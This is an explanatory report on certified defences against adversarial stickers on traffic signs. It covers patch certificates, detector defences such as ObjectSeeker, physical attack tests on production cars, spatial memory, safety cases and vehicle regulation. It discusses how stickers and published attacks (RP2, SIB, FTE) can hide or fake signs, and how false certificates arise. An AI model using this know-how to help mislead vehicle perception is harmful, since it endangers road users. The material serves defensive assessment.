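Anyone with a counterexample can expose a false certificate by running the deployed network on the original image and the counterexample and measuring the distance between them. Confirming a valid certificate takes more work. For interval bounds, the verifier could record the range of every neuron, and a small separate program could recompute each range with safe rounding. For PatchCleanser, the checker would have to repeat the 666 predictions, and for smoothing it could repeat the vote with its own noise.

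Such a check is reliable only to the extent that it describes the deployed network accurately. The certifier that Murray attacked had a formal proof, but the proof assumed that the network ran in exact arithmetic. Murray used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the theory behind the repair. The Python program that issues the repaired certificates has no such proof, so a programming error could still produce a false certificate.

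### Compared with a sticker

For an honestly built system, rounding and sampling errors matter far less than changes outside the threat model. The false certificates on Murray's normally trained 32-bit networks had radii more than a million times smaller than the change made by a modest sticker. Reducing α by a factor of a million shrinks the largest radius by about 7% at 100,000 copies. But better arithmetic would not make a patch certificate cover a poster over the whole sign.

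A dishonest supplier can tamper with the weights or rig the classifier to produce impressive certificates on a known test set. Mismatches between the certified and the deployed network probably deserve the most attention, since they require no attacker and can return with every software update. It is unknown how often they would cause false certificates in cars. Jin and colleagues knew of no certified defence in use in 2022, and the experiments described here used general image sets, not road signs.

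## From one certified image to the vehicle's reading of a sign

A patch certificate covers one cropped picture. A car's reading of a sign also depends on a detector, many frames, a memory of earlier detections and sometimes a map. Some of these can make a valid certificate useless, and others can correct a classifier's error.

### Finding the sign

An unprotected detector weakens the classifier's guarantee. If the detector misses a sign, the classifier receives no crop and its certificate is irrelevant. The patch certificate also doesn't cover a crop taken from a misplaced box.

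ObjectSeeker (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a masking defence that protects the detector against stickers that hide objects. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the frame. For each line it runs the detector twice, blanking out one side and then the other. With the unmasked frame, that makes 121 runs. If a line passes beside the sticker, one of its two masks removes the sticker completely, and the detector may recognize the sign from the part that is left.

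The masked runs produce many duplicate boxes. The program drops a box from a masked run if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the unmasked frame. An attacker could plant a box to get a good one dropped, so the proof has to allow for this. Suppose the detector finds exactly the left half of a stop sign in a masked frame. To remove that box, a planted "stop" box must cover more than 60% of it, and therefore more than 30% of the sign. Whether or not the original box is dropped, the output contains a "stop" box that covers more than 30% of the sign.

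Certified recall is the share of labelled objects that have such a guarantee. The table gives results in percent for a square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs. Average precision is a score that falls when the detector misses objects or draws false boxes.

| Detector and images | Average precision, undefended | Average precision, defended | Certified recall, patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
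|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| Swin, VOC | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |

The last column applies to a sticker on a sign. Even those figures overstate the protection, because they count an object as certified if the guaranteed box overlaps it at all. A box around only a sliver of a sign would count, but the classifier couldn't use that crop to read the sign. The attacker may also add a false "speed limit" box beside the correct one.

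ObjectSeeker also cannot certify a small, distant sign against a sticker placed anywhere on it, because its lines are too far apart. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the vertical lines are about 62 pixels apart and the horizontal lines about 35, so at most one of each crosses a sign 32 pixels wide. If the sticker sits where two lines cross, every mask that removes it also removes the whole sign. Lines eight times as dense would help, but they would require 961 runs per frame.

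Certified recall on 200 VOC images was 5.1% with two patches on the object, each covering 0.5% of the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared nine empirical and two certified defences with one to three patches. ObjectSeeker lost relatively little performance as patches were added, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with their number. Two empirical defences, PAD and NutNet, kept an average precision above 80% at every patch count and outperformed the certified ones. That result is for one attack method and does not rule out a stronger attack on PAD or NutNet.

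*PatchDEMUX* certifies which kinds of object a picture contains. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each, so it can also limit how many false labels a patch adds. On COCO, its average precision was 85.3% on clean images and 44.9% in the certified worst case. It does not locate the objects, so a car would still need a detector to tell which road a sign applies to.

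### Labelling every pixel

Segmentation, which assigns a label to each pixel, could locate signs without boxes. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certify it with a network whose scores cannot change faster than a fixed rate L. If the top label at a pixel leads the next by m, no change to the image with an L2 norm below

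m / (√2 L)

can alter that pixel's label. To bound the damage over the whole picture, the program assumes that the attacker flips the least robust pixels first, and that the squares of their radii add up. If the two smallest radii are 0.03 and 0.04, flipping both takes a change of at least 0.05.

On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, at least 81.8% of pixels kept the correct label under any change of size 0.1. Randomized smoothing reached 83.1% with 80 network runs per image, but took about 62 seconds instead of 0.1 seconds.

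These certificates do not cover stickers, because changing one colour value of one pixel by 25 brightness steps uses up the entire norm of 0.1. The average is also a poor measure of how well a network labels signs. A sign of 64 by 64 pixels fills 0.4% of a Cityscapes image at the tested size, so a network could mislabel all of it and still score above 99%. The method can produce a separate figure for any chosen group of pixels, and a figure for the signs alone would be more useful.

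### Thirty tests on production cars

The best evidence on how the later stages affect an attack comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They chose three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that hide signs from detectors. All three had worked in the physical world on networks the attacker had not seen. None of the code was public, so they had to rebuild the attacks. They computed each pattern on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would carry over to the cars' unknown software.

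Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph speed limit signs, which made five pairs of car and sign, and each pair was tested with six patterns. Wang and colleagues ran the tests in sunshine on the roof of a parking structure, at 5 mph, from about 50 metres away. They ran each combination three times and counted the attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have.

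| Car | Sign | Patterns tried | Patterns that worked | Reading kept after the sign vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, the pattern hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar networks. One of the two successful patterns was an RP2 pattern, although the original paper reported only 18.9% for that attack on unfamiliar networks. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car.

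Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any single combination, because the true success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands.

### What the car remembers

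The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign in every run. Ordinary tracking software drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the reading until they had passed the sign's position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

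Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To fake one, it has to succeed only once. If each of n moments is independent and the attack succeeds with probability p, the chances are

pⁿ for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for faking one.

| Success at each moment | Hidden through 10 moments | Faked at least once in 10 |
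|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | more than 99.99% |

Successive frames are not really independent. If all ten succeed or fail together, both chances are p. The direction of the effect does not depend on independence, because hiding a sign in all ten frames can never be easier than hiding it in the hardest one.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to reassess the three attacks. They photographed printed attacks on stop signs outdoors from up to 30 metres, measured the success rate in each five-metre band, and calculated the chance of hiding the sign throughout an approach at 25 to 35 mph. The table gives percentages for attacks on a known network and the average for six unfamiliar ones.

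| Attack | Known network, average frame | Known network, whole approach | Unfamiliar networks, average frame | Unfamiliar networks, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Over a whole approach, RP2 and FTE did worse on the network they were designed for than on unfamiliar ones. A low success rate in one distance band is enough to cause this. FTE, for example, hid the sign from the network it was designed for in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The calculated rates are much higher for false-sign attacks. SIB's reached 87.6% on the network it was designed for and 64.2% on unfamiliar ones.

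Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on real cars. Their results only partly support this, because all six patterns failed on C1, which did not keep its readings, and both successful attacks were against a car that did keep them. Differences between the cars' networks and the detectors used to design the attacks probably matter at least as much.

The low speed also gave the cars more time to detect the sign. If a car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 opportunities over 50 metres at 5 mph, but only three at 35 mph. If p = 0.9 and the moments are independent, the probability of hiding the sign would be about 10% at the lower speed and 73% at the higher one. The 6.67% may therefore understate the risk at normal speeds.

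### Ten frames with certificates

The same asymmetry applies to defences. Memory strengthens a certificate against hiding. If a detector's guarantee covers just one frame of the approach, the car finds the sign in that frame despite the sticker and stores the reading. But memory weakens a guarantee against a wrong label, because one uncertified frame may be enough to store a false reading. A car that takes a majority vote over ten frames needs certified recovery in six of them. The guarantees for individual frames can be combined without assuming independence, since each covers every possible sticker of the permitted size.

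The 60% certified accuracy that Saxena and colleagues reached on GTSRB is a share of different test images, not the chance that a particular sign gets a certificate in each new frame. We therefore can't use it to work out how many frames of one approach would qualify, or multiply it to get a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of ten certified frames in a row. One stop sign might qualify in every frame, while a speed limit sign whose digits disappear under a mask might never qualify. If certified accuracy were 60% at each of ten distances, the share of signs certified at all ten could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, and the share certified at least once could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

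A designer might program the car to act only on certified readings. The next table shows the effect this could have if a frame had a 60% chance of yielding a correct certified reading and a 1% chance of yielding a particular wrong one. Both figures are illustrative.

| Certified readings required, out of 10 | Correct sign accepted, independent frames | Correct sign accepted, identical frames | False sign accepted, independent frames | False sign accepted, identical frames |
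|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 60% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 60% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | practically 0 | 1% |

Requiring three agreeing certificates would solve most of the problem if frames were independent, but it achieves nothing if they are nearly identical, and the car then ignores 40% of signs even when nobody attacks. When a car approaches a real sign, the frames fall somewhere between these two cases. Repetition does not help against an imitation sign on a poster, because the imitation can be certified in frame after frame.

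An attacker can also exploit the rule by preventing certificates. Under the masking rule that Zhou and colleagues analyzed, a frame whose sticker fools the base classifier gets either no certificate or one for the wrong label. A sticker that fools the classifier in every frame therefore leaves the car with no correct certified reading. Unless the car has a safe fallback, this has the same effect as hiding a stop sign.

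When a car's readings of a sign conflict, the outcome depends on which one it keeps. Wang and colleagues point out that if later readings cannot replace earlier ones, the car uses the farthest detection, and if they can, it uses the nearest one for a speed limit. A patch certificate gives the weakest guarantee for the farthest detection, because camera processing spreads a sticker's effect over a larger part of the crop when the sign is small.

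### Maps, lasers and the planner

A map can strengthen the camera's reading because a sticker on a sign does not change the map. If the map gives 30 km/h and the camera reads 80, the car has a reason for caution. But the map may not include roadworks and other temporary signs. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that the cars combine the camera with other sources. A map could not have helped the cars in their tests either, because the signs stood on a roof, where no map would show them.

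Xiang and colleagues suggest in their survey that a car could use depth measurements when the camera image cannot be certified. A laser scanner can measure a sign's outline, which a flat sticker leaves unchanged, so the car could use it to detect when an octagonal sign has been misread as a speed limit. The scanner would be little help in telling a 30 from an 80 on identical boards. A fallback also gives the attacker some control, because anyone who can block the certificate can choose when the car relies on the other source. The car may be worse off if that source is an outdated map.

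A wrong label matters only if it changes what the planner does. In a queue moving at 20 km/h, misreading a 30 km/h limit as 50 km/h does not change the car's speed, but on an empty street it could. Wang and colleagues judged success by the dashboard display, so their results do not show whether any car would have failed to brake.

A guarantee about the planner's action can be easier to obtain than one about the label. Suppose the car classifies the sign under each of the 36 single masks and adopts the lowest speed limit predicted. One mask hides the sticker. If the network classifies the clean sign correctly under that mask, the true limit is among the predictions, and the adopted limit cannot exceed it. This requires 36 correct predictions on the clean sign instead of 666. However, a sticker could make the car drive very slowly on a fast road, which is also dangerous.

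### The time between two frames

Wang and colleagues take 20 frames a second as a common camera rate, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each frame. At 30 frames a second, that falls to 33 milliseconds.

| Method | Network runs per frame | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker | 121 | 40 ms with eight graphics cards |
| Segmentation by Massena and colleagues | 1 | about 100 ms |
| Segmentation with randomized smoothing | 80 | about 62 s |

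ObjectSeeker meets the time budget at the lower frame rate only with eight graphics cards and further optimization, and even then it leaves 10 milliseconds for everything else. Massena and colleagues' method takes two frames' worth of time on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, although they describe it as suitable for real-time use.

A car with spatial memory might need to run the full defence only once per second to find a sign that stays in view for three seconds. It would then have to ignore readings from the undefended frames, because an attacker could use them to plant a false sign. It would also react later than if it defended every frame.

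In its 40 milliseconds, ObjectSeeker produces a more robust list of boxes but no certificate. Its certification procedure needs the object's true position and the patch's size and shape, so it works only on annotated test images. A vehicle that accepts only certified readings could not use it. Massena and colleagues offer a version of their certificate that needs no true labels, but it guarantees only that the predicted labels stay the same.

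### Proofs for the whole chain

In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues wrote that existing research had certified only parts of a vehicle's perception and listed certifying the end-to-end system as an open question. They were unsure whether this would be easier, because several robust modules could support one another, or harder, because the system is more complex. Since then, most progress has been on single images. In late 2025, Lyu and colleagues still listed video as future work for their masking defence.

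Connecting even the first two stages takes a lot of computation. The detector's guarantee would have to limit where the box can lie, and the classifier would need a certificate for every crop within those limits. If each of the box's four edges could move by one pixel in either direction, there would be 3⁴ = 81 possible crops. PatchCleanser makes 666 predictions per crop, so certifying one sign in one frame would take 53,946 network runs. ObjectSeeker guarantees only some overlap between the box and the sign, a much looser limit than one pixel, so there would be far more crops to check.

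## What a certificate can support in a vehicle safety case

Nobody can yet prove that a whole vehicle will respond correctly to a doctored sign, so a manufacturer has to combine partial proofs with tests and analysis, usually in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Robustness certificates can serve as evidence in a safety case, but for a much narrower claim than "the sign classifier is certified robust to stickers".

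### Claims, arguments and evidence

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposes that makers of low-speed automated vehicles submit safety case reports to the regulator. Each report would contain evidence about the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the tests and safety management. It would also contain a safety argument explaining why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the safety claim. The table shows how a small part of a safety case might look for a car that reads speed limits.

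| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A sticker on a speed limit sign does not make the car drive dangerously fast. |
| Argument | Either the car reads the sign correctly, or it recognizes that the reading is unreliable and chooses a safe speed. |
| Evidence | Certified accuracy, tests with printed stickers, tests of the fallback |
| Assumptions | The sticker is no larger than a stated size, and the camera delivers a usable picture of the sign. |

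Certified accuracy is measured on cropped test images, but the safety claim is about the speed of a car. The safety case has to connect the two with evidence of what the camera, detector, classifier and planner each do.

The AMLAS method, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, sets out this argument for a machine-learned component. The method has six stages: the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Robustness is a requirement in the second stage and is verified in the fifth, by testing or formal proof.

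In a safety case, an analysis of likely stickers should determine the size of patch that the defence must withstand. In work on certificates, researchers often choose a size that allows comparison with earlier defences. A manufacturer who copies that size from a paper would be using a requirement that nobody has derived from road conditions.

The safety case also has to stay valid after the car is sold. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) covers development, manufacturing, operation and maintenance, and decommissioning. Certified accuracy is evidence from development, so the case also needs evidence, from manufacturing and from every later software update, that the car still runs the network the developers certified.

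### One sticker, two standards

Which standard applies to a sticker on a sign depends on who put it there and why. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but its sensors or algorithms cannot handle a situation, such as a sign partly covered by snow or a football fan's sticker. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

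A patch certificate covers every pattern within the permitted square, whatever the intent behind it, so the same result can be used to analyze both accidental stickers and deliberate attacks. It is more useful for attacks, because an attacker looks for the worst pattern, which ordinary tests would probably miss. For accidental stickers, a survey of road signs could show how often they occur, and ordinary tests could show how often they cause errors.

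Other standards describe how to argue for the safety of a learned component. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety standards for road vehicles to artificial intelligence and calls for an assurance argument that includes robustness among the relevant properties. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems* gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring vehicles that drive themselves under at least some conditions, and outlines cybersecurity considerations.

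ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to covering certificates. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including their stability, which means that the output stays the same over a stated range of inputs. The standard can help a manufacturer document what it has proved, but not decide which range of inputs represents the stickers on real roads. None of these standards sets a minimum certified accuracy for traffic signs.

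### How feasible is the attack?

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the risk from an attack depends on how much harm it could do and how feasible it is. One accepted way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that the attacker needs.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examine how to apply this kind of analysis to traffic sign recognition. They separate a system's own vulnerabilities from the external threat, which includes the attacker's goals and abilities. They also divide feasibility into reproducibility (whether someone can make a published attack work from the paper or its code) and applicability (whether the attack works under real conditions). Both can be low for attacks with strong published results, as Wang and colleagues found when they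 rebuilt three such attacks for tests on production cars.

A low rating may not last, though. Metzen and Yatsura point out that once someone finds a pattern that works, others can share it and use it against every vehicle with the same perception software. Finding the pattern takes expertise and probably access to the network, but copying it takes a printer and a minute at the roadside. An analysis that considers only the first attacker therefore underestimates the risk to a fleet.

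A certificate reduces the system's vulnerability to one kind of attack, but whether it reduces the risk depends on the attacks that remain. Suppose a certificate covers stickers up to 10 cm wide. A 15 cm sticker takes no more skill or money, so making the car misread a sign would be almost as feasible as before. The feasibility rating should fall only if larger stickers are clearly harder to use, for instance if people notice and report them. A designer could test this with road users before choosing the patch size to certify.

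It also matters whether the attacker can choose the sign. If ten different signs along a road resemble the test images, a certified accuracy of 60% means that about four of them would probably lack a guarantee. An attacker who wants to cause trouble anywhere on that road can look for one of those four. The 60% is more relevant if the attacker has to use one particular sign, such as the stop sign at a certain junction.

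Hamon and Junklewitz write that a lack of meaningful metrics and test data often rules out a quantitative risk analysis, although formal verification might eventually make a more rigorous one possible. They also note that safeguards outside the neural network can reduce the risk. A road authority that inspects signs regularly limits how long a sticker of any size can work.

### What the law asks for

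UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity part of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. It covers both the vehicle and the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system. The manufacturer must have processes to identify, assess and treat risks, and the authority issues a certificate of compliance for the management system. A safety case that also cites robustness certificates should distinguish them from this certificate of compliance.

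Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and explicitly lists adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. It does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because Article 2(2) exempts AI systems covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, including the EU's vehicle approval regulations, from most of the Act. Instead, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it adopts certain further rules under the vehicle regulations. Manufacturers therefore have to look for their duties in vehicle law.

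The European Union's approval rules for automated driving systems already require something close to a safety case. Because tests alone are not enough for systems this complex, manufacturers must also document that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk in the relevant scenarios over its lifetime. Robustness evidence is therefore most clearly justified where the manufacturer or the authority counts a doctored sign as a relevant scenario.

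A new UN regulation would apply a similar approach in more countries. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The binding regulation still needed a further legal step, although headlines called the rules adopted. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) told the underlying agreement's member countries that the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. In early October 2026, almost four months of that period remained.

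The forum also approved a parallel text for countries outside the type-approval system, such as the United States and China. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, that text is a non-binding template, and each country decides whether to turn it into law. Both texts cover systems that do all the driving under certain conditions, including systems that may ask a person to take over. They do not cover driver assistance, so they do not apply to a car that only displays speed limits.

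According to the same summary, a manufacturer must use a documented safety case of claims, arguments and evidence to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Other requirements cover cybersecurity, software updates, fallback strategies and monitoring after release. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, also lists a valid safety case among the contents of the parallel draft. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

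This allows certificates but does not require them. It also lets the manufacturer compare the car with a careful driver. People can usually still read a sign with the stickers used in these attacks, so a careful driver would recognize it. If the car cannot, it does worse than that driver in this situation, although the overall comparison may depend on how rare the situation is. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed guidance under which manufacturers may choose how to define the careful driver but should explain their choice.

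Reporting rules may need clarification. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat identified to a safety-relevant control unit, replacing narrower wording about compromised units. A sticker on a sign does not compromise a control unit, because the computer is working normally on a misleading image. Even under the wider wording, a manufacturer might not realize that it has to report a doctored sign.

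### Rewriting the claim

The results of Saxena and colleagues on GTSRB show how far a claim about stickers has to shrink before the evidence supports it. Their best network, a ResNet-50 retrained with masks and defended by PatchCleanser, reached a certified accuracy of 60.0%. A supplier might summarize this as

*The sign classifier is certified robust to stickers.*

The first problem is that a certificate belongs to an image, not to a classifier. The percentage also needs its base, which is 2,000 test images that an attacker had not touched. A better version is

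*For 60.0% of 2,000 cropped GTSRB test images, the defended classifier gives the correct label despite a sticker.*

"Sticker" is still too broad a term for what the proof covers, which is one patch that fits within an upright square of 20 by 20 pixels, in a crop of 128 by 128 pixels. The proof does not cover a second patch or a change to any pixel outside the square. For now, the claim has to be stated only in pixels, although adding "11.7 cm on a 75 cm sign" would make it easier to picture. Nobody has tested this defence with printed stickers, and camera processing can spread a sticker's effect beyond its edge.

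The average also does not show the result for each sign class. The certified share of speed limit signs after retraining has not been published, so the safety case should state that the evidence does not establish that share.

Finally, the claim should say what happens to the other 40% of images. PatchCleanser still returns a label for them, and that label is often right, but it has no guarantee against a patch. With all these corrections, the claim reads:

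*For 60.0% of 2,000 clean, cropped GTSRB test images, the tested version of the defended ResNet-50 gives the correct label whatever an attacker puts in one region that fits within an upright square of 20 by 20 pixels in the 128 by 128 pixel crop, provided that no other pixel changes. The percentage is an average over the signs tested, and the share for each class, including speed limits, is not established. For the remaining 40.0%, the classifier returns a label without this guarantee. Without any attack, it mislabels 6.3% of the images.*

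The evidence supports this claim if the program computed the predictions correctly. To extend the claim from the 2,000 images to GTSRB as a whole, the supplier should allow for sampling error. If the images are a random sample, the certified share is at least 58% with 95% confidence. Extending the claim to a particular country's roads would require pictures from those roads.

The long version is less attractive, but an assessor can check it. It also shows which further evidence would help most, starting with certified accuracy by class.

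### What the vehicle claim still assumes

To get from the rewritten claim to safe driving past a doctored sign, a safety case needs the assumptions in the next table.

| Assumption | Evidence it needs | Does the evidence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses one sticker within the size limit | An analysis of likely attacks and of the remaining ways to cause the same error | In part. Researchers have shown attacks outside the limit, but not how often to expect them |
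| Pixels outside the patch keep their values | Photographs of signs with and without stickers, taken with the vehicle's camera and processed by its software | Apparently not for any certified defence |
| The detector finds the sign and draws the right box | A guarantee that limits where the box can lie despite the sticker | No. ObjectSeeker guarantees only some overlap with the sign |
| The complete defence reads clean signs correctly | Error rates by class, on pictures from the roads where the car will drive | In part, as averages on GTSRB |
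| The certified share is high enough for every important class | Certified accuracy and number of images for each class | Not published for the retrained networks |
| The car runs the network that the developers certified | Certification repeated on the vehicle's chip after every update | Feasible for masking defences, but not shown for a production car |
| The certifying program is correct | An independent checker and a review of rounding and preprocessing | In part, for some methods on general images |
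| The defence finishes in time | Timing on the vehicle's own hardware | Not for 666 predictions per sign at normal frame rates |
| The car behaves safely without a certificate | Driving tests in which certificates are missing for long periods | Apparently not for traffic signs |

The last row often gets the least attention in research on certificates, but it may matter most to the car. Suppose the car acts only on certified readings and uses a fallback otherwise. For an attack on a given kind of sign, let q be the probability that the attacker exceeds the threat model, m the probability that the complete defence misreads the clean sign, s the probability of an unsound computation, and f the probability that the fallback fails when there is no certificate. Then

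P(dangerous reading | attack) ≤ q + m + s + f.

The first three terms limit the risk from certified errors, and the last limits the risk from uncertified signs. If the attacker picked signs at random from the GTSRB test images, m would be 0.063. With f at 0.05 and the other two terms at zero, the limit would be 11.3%. Raising certified accuracy from 60% to 90% would make the fallback necessary less often at ordinary signs, but it would not lower this limit unless it also reduced m or f.

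The formula leaves out detector and planner errors. Its result is also less favourable if the attacker chooses the sign, because m is close to 1 for a sign that the defence always misreads.

### Comparing designs before release

Certificates are most useful during development, when engineers know the correct label of every test image and can be sure that nobody has altered the images. In the retraining experiment, for example, the normally trained ResNet-50 was 1.3 percentage points more accurate on clean signs than the retrained one, but PatchCleanser could certify hardly any signs with the normally trained network. Engineers who expect patch attacks could reasonably choose the retrained network despite its slightly lower accuracy.

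The ranking of designs can change with the threat model. Column voting, for example, ranks differently when the patch is a long strip instead of a square. A comparison should therefore include several patch shapes and sizes. Its results depend on the proof method as well as the network, because a conservative method may fail to certify a robust design.

If two designs are tested on separate samples of 2,000 images and their certified accuracies are near 60%, a gap of less than about three percentage points could be due to sampling alone. Testing both designs on the same images usually narrows this uncertainty. The uncertainty is larger for single classes. With 43 equally common classes, 2,000 images would leave about 46 for each, and a certified accuracy of 60% would be uncertain by about 14 points either way. Using all 12,630 GTSRB test images would reduce this to about six points.

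To make comparisons more useful to people choosing a method, Cullen and colleagues suggest reporting memory use, computing time and how much of the work can run in parallel, since a method that is slow on one processor may be fast on many. They cite VNN-COMP, a competition that runs verification programs in the same computing environment, as proof that such comparisons are possible, though it does not cover randomized smoothing. They also ask for test data closer to the intended use and for context that explains a radius, because a radius of 2 means little to a user who does not know whether other clean images lie within that distance.

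### When no certificate appears

A second use is to trigger a fallback in the moving car when a certificate is missing. Cullen and colleagues support a version of this idea, arguing that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information a certification method currently provides.

A missing certificate is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that someone has attacked the sign. Suppose the car issues a certificate when all 666 masked predictions agree with the label for the unmasked image. Based on the results for the retrained ResNet-50, between 38% and 42% of clean test signs would then have no certificate. If attackers had altered one sign in 100,000, at most about one in 38,000 signs without a certificate would have been attacked. A car that reported each missing certificate as an attack would give its operator a great many false alarms.

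The fallback therefore has to be something the car can do often. It could check a map, wait for a closer view, or keep to the lowest speed limit predicted from the masked copies. Emergency braking would be a poor choice because many clean signs also lack certificates and an attacker could trigger it. The safety case should include tests in which every sign on a route lacks a certificate, since a few stickers or an unusual type of sign could cause this.

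A fleet operator could learn more from missing certificates by comparing each sign with its own history. If a sign has regularly received a certificate in similar light and now does not, something about the sign or the camera has probably changed, and the operator could ask for an inspection. This would fit the monitoring that the new UN rules require, but it would need a trial to measure how often weather and traffic also cause missing certificates. It would also miss an attack that produces a certificate for the wrong label, unless the operator compares labels as well.

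Metzen and Yatsura, of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, argue instead that automated vehicles should contain a fail-safe fallback component that is certifiably robust to patches, fast, and accurate on clean images. The main network could then stay as accurate as possible, while the fallback protects against patches.

Their paper focuses on the classifier and does not specify how a vehicle would switch between the two. The certified component would probably have to run all the time, because a network fooled by a sticker may show no sign of error. BagCert is fast enough to make this plausible. The difficulty is that the two would sometimes disagree on clean signs. If the main network were right on 98% of them and the fallback on 86%, which is BagCert's accuracy on general photographs, they would disagree on at least 12%. The car would need a rule for these cases, such as choosing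 the lower speed limit, and the guarantee would then depend on that rule.

### When a certificate appears

The third use is to treat a certificate as a sign that the label is right. This use has the weakest support, although the word "certified" suggests it. It works fairly well on clean signs. The retrained ResNet-50 mislabels only 2.1% of all clean test signs when they are unmasked, so under the rule above, at most 3.4% of those that receive a certificate could have a wrong label.

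The same rule fails when a sticker has made the network misread a sign, because any certificate for that sign is for the wrong label. A certificate can therefore be good evidence that the label is correct when attacks are rare, but it is no evidence of this once an attack has succeeded. A safety case could use certificates to estimate everyday errors, but it should not treat them as protection against attackers.

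Voting defences can certify the right label on an attacked sign, but a safety case that relies on such a certificate still needs evidence for the assumptions about the attacker and the clean sign.

### Should certificates become a requirement?

In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues expect certifiable robustness to become a standard for designing and manufacturing vehicles that rely on artificial intelligence, because unexpected failures are intolerable in such vehicles. They do not claim that the methods are ready, and they warn that a defence that lowers clean accuracy by ten percentage points or more could make a vehicle unsafe even when nobody attacks it.

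Cullen and colleagues doubt that certificates, as researchers now present them, improve security at all. They fear "security theater", in which a company points to its guarantees and neglects other precautions. They want security to rest on several continuously monitored measures, as general standards for information security and AI risk already require. They ask how a certificate should inform the other parts of such a system. They also note that a small organization might satisfy an auditor simply by recording its certificates, so a useful calculation could become a formality.

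Their paper answers two objections. The first is that even a partial guarantee is better than none. They agree that any improvement helps, but think a misleading presentation can cancel the benefit. The second is that researchers write for experts and are not responsible for how others interpret their results. They reply that decisions about AI systems also involve people without technical training, who depend on clear explanations of the limits.

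The argument about false security is plausible, but it rests on a prediction about how people behave. Cullen and colleagues report no study of engineers, regulators or drivers who relied too much on a certificate. They call for research on this, citing work on how people understand privacy guarantees. Their proposals, which do not depend on the results of that research, include better comparisons, restricted access to certificates, and open, audited software modelled on the OpenDP project for privacy protection.

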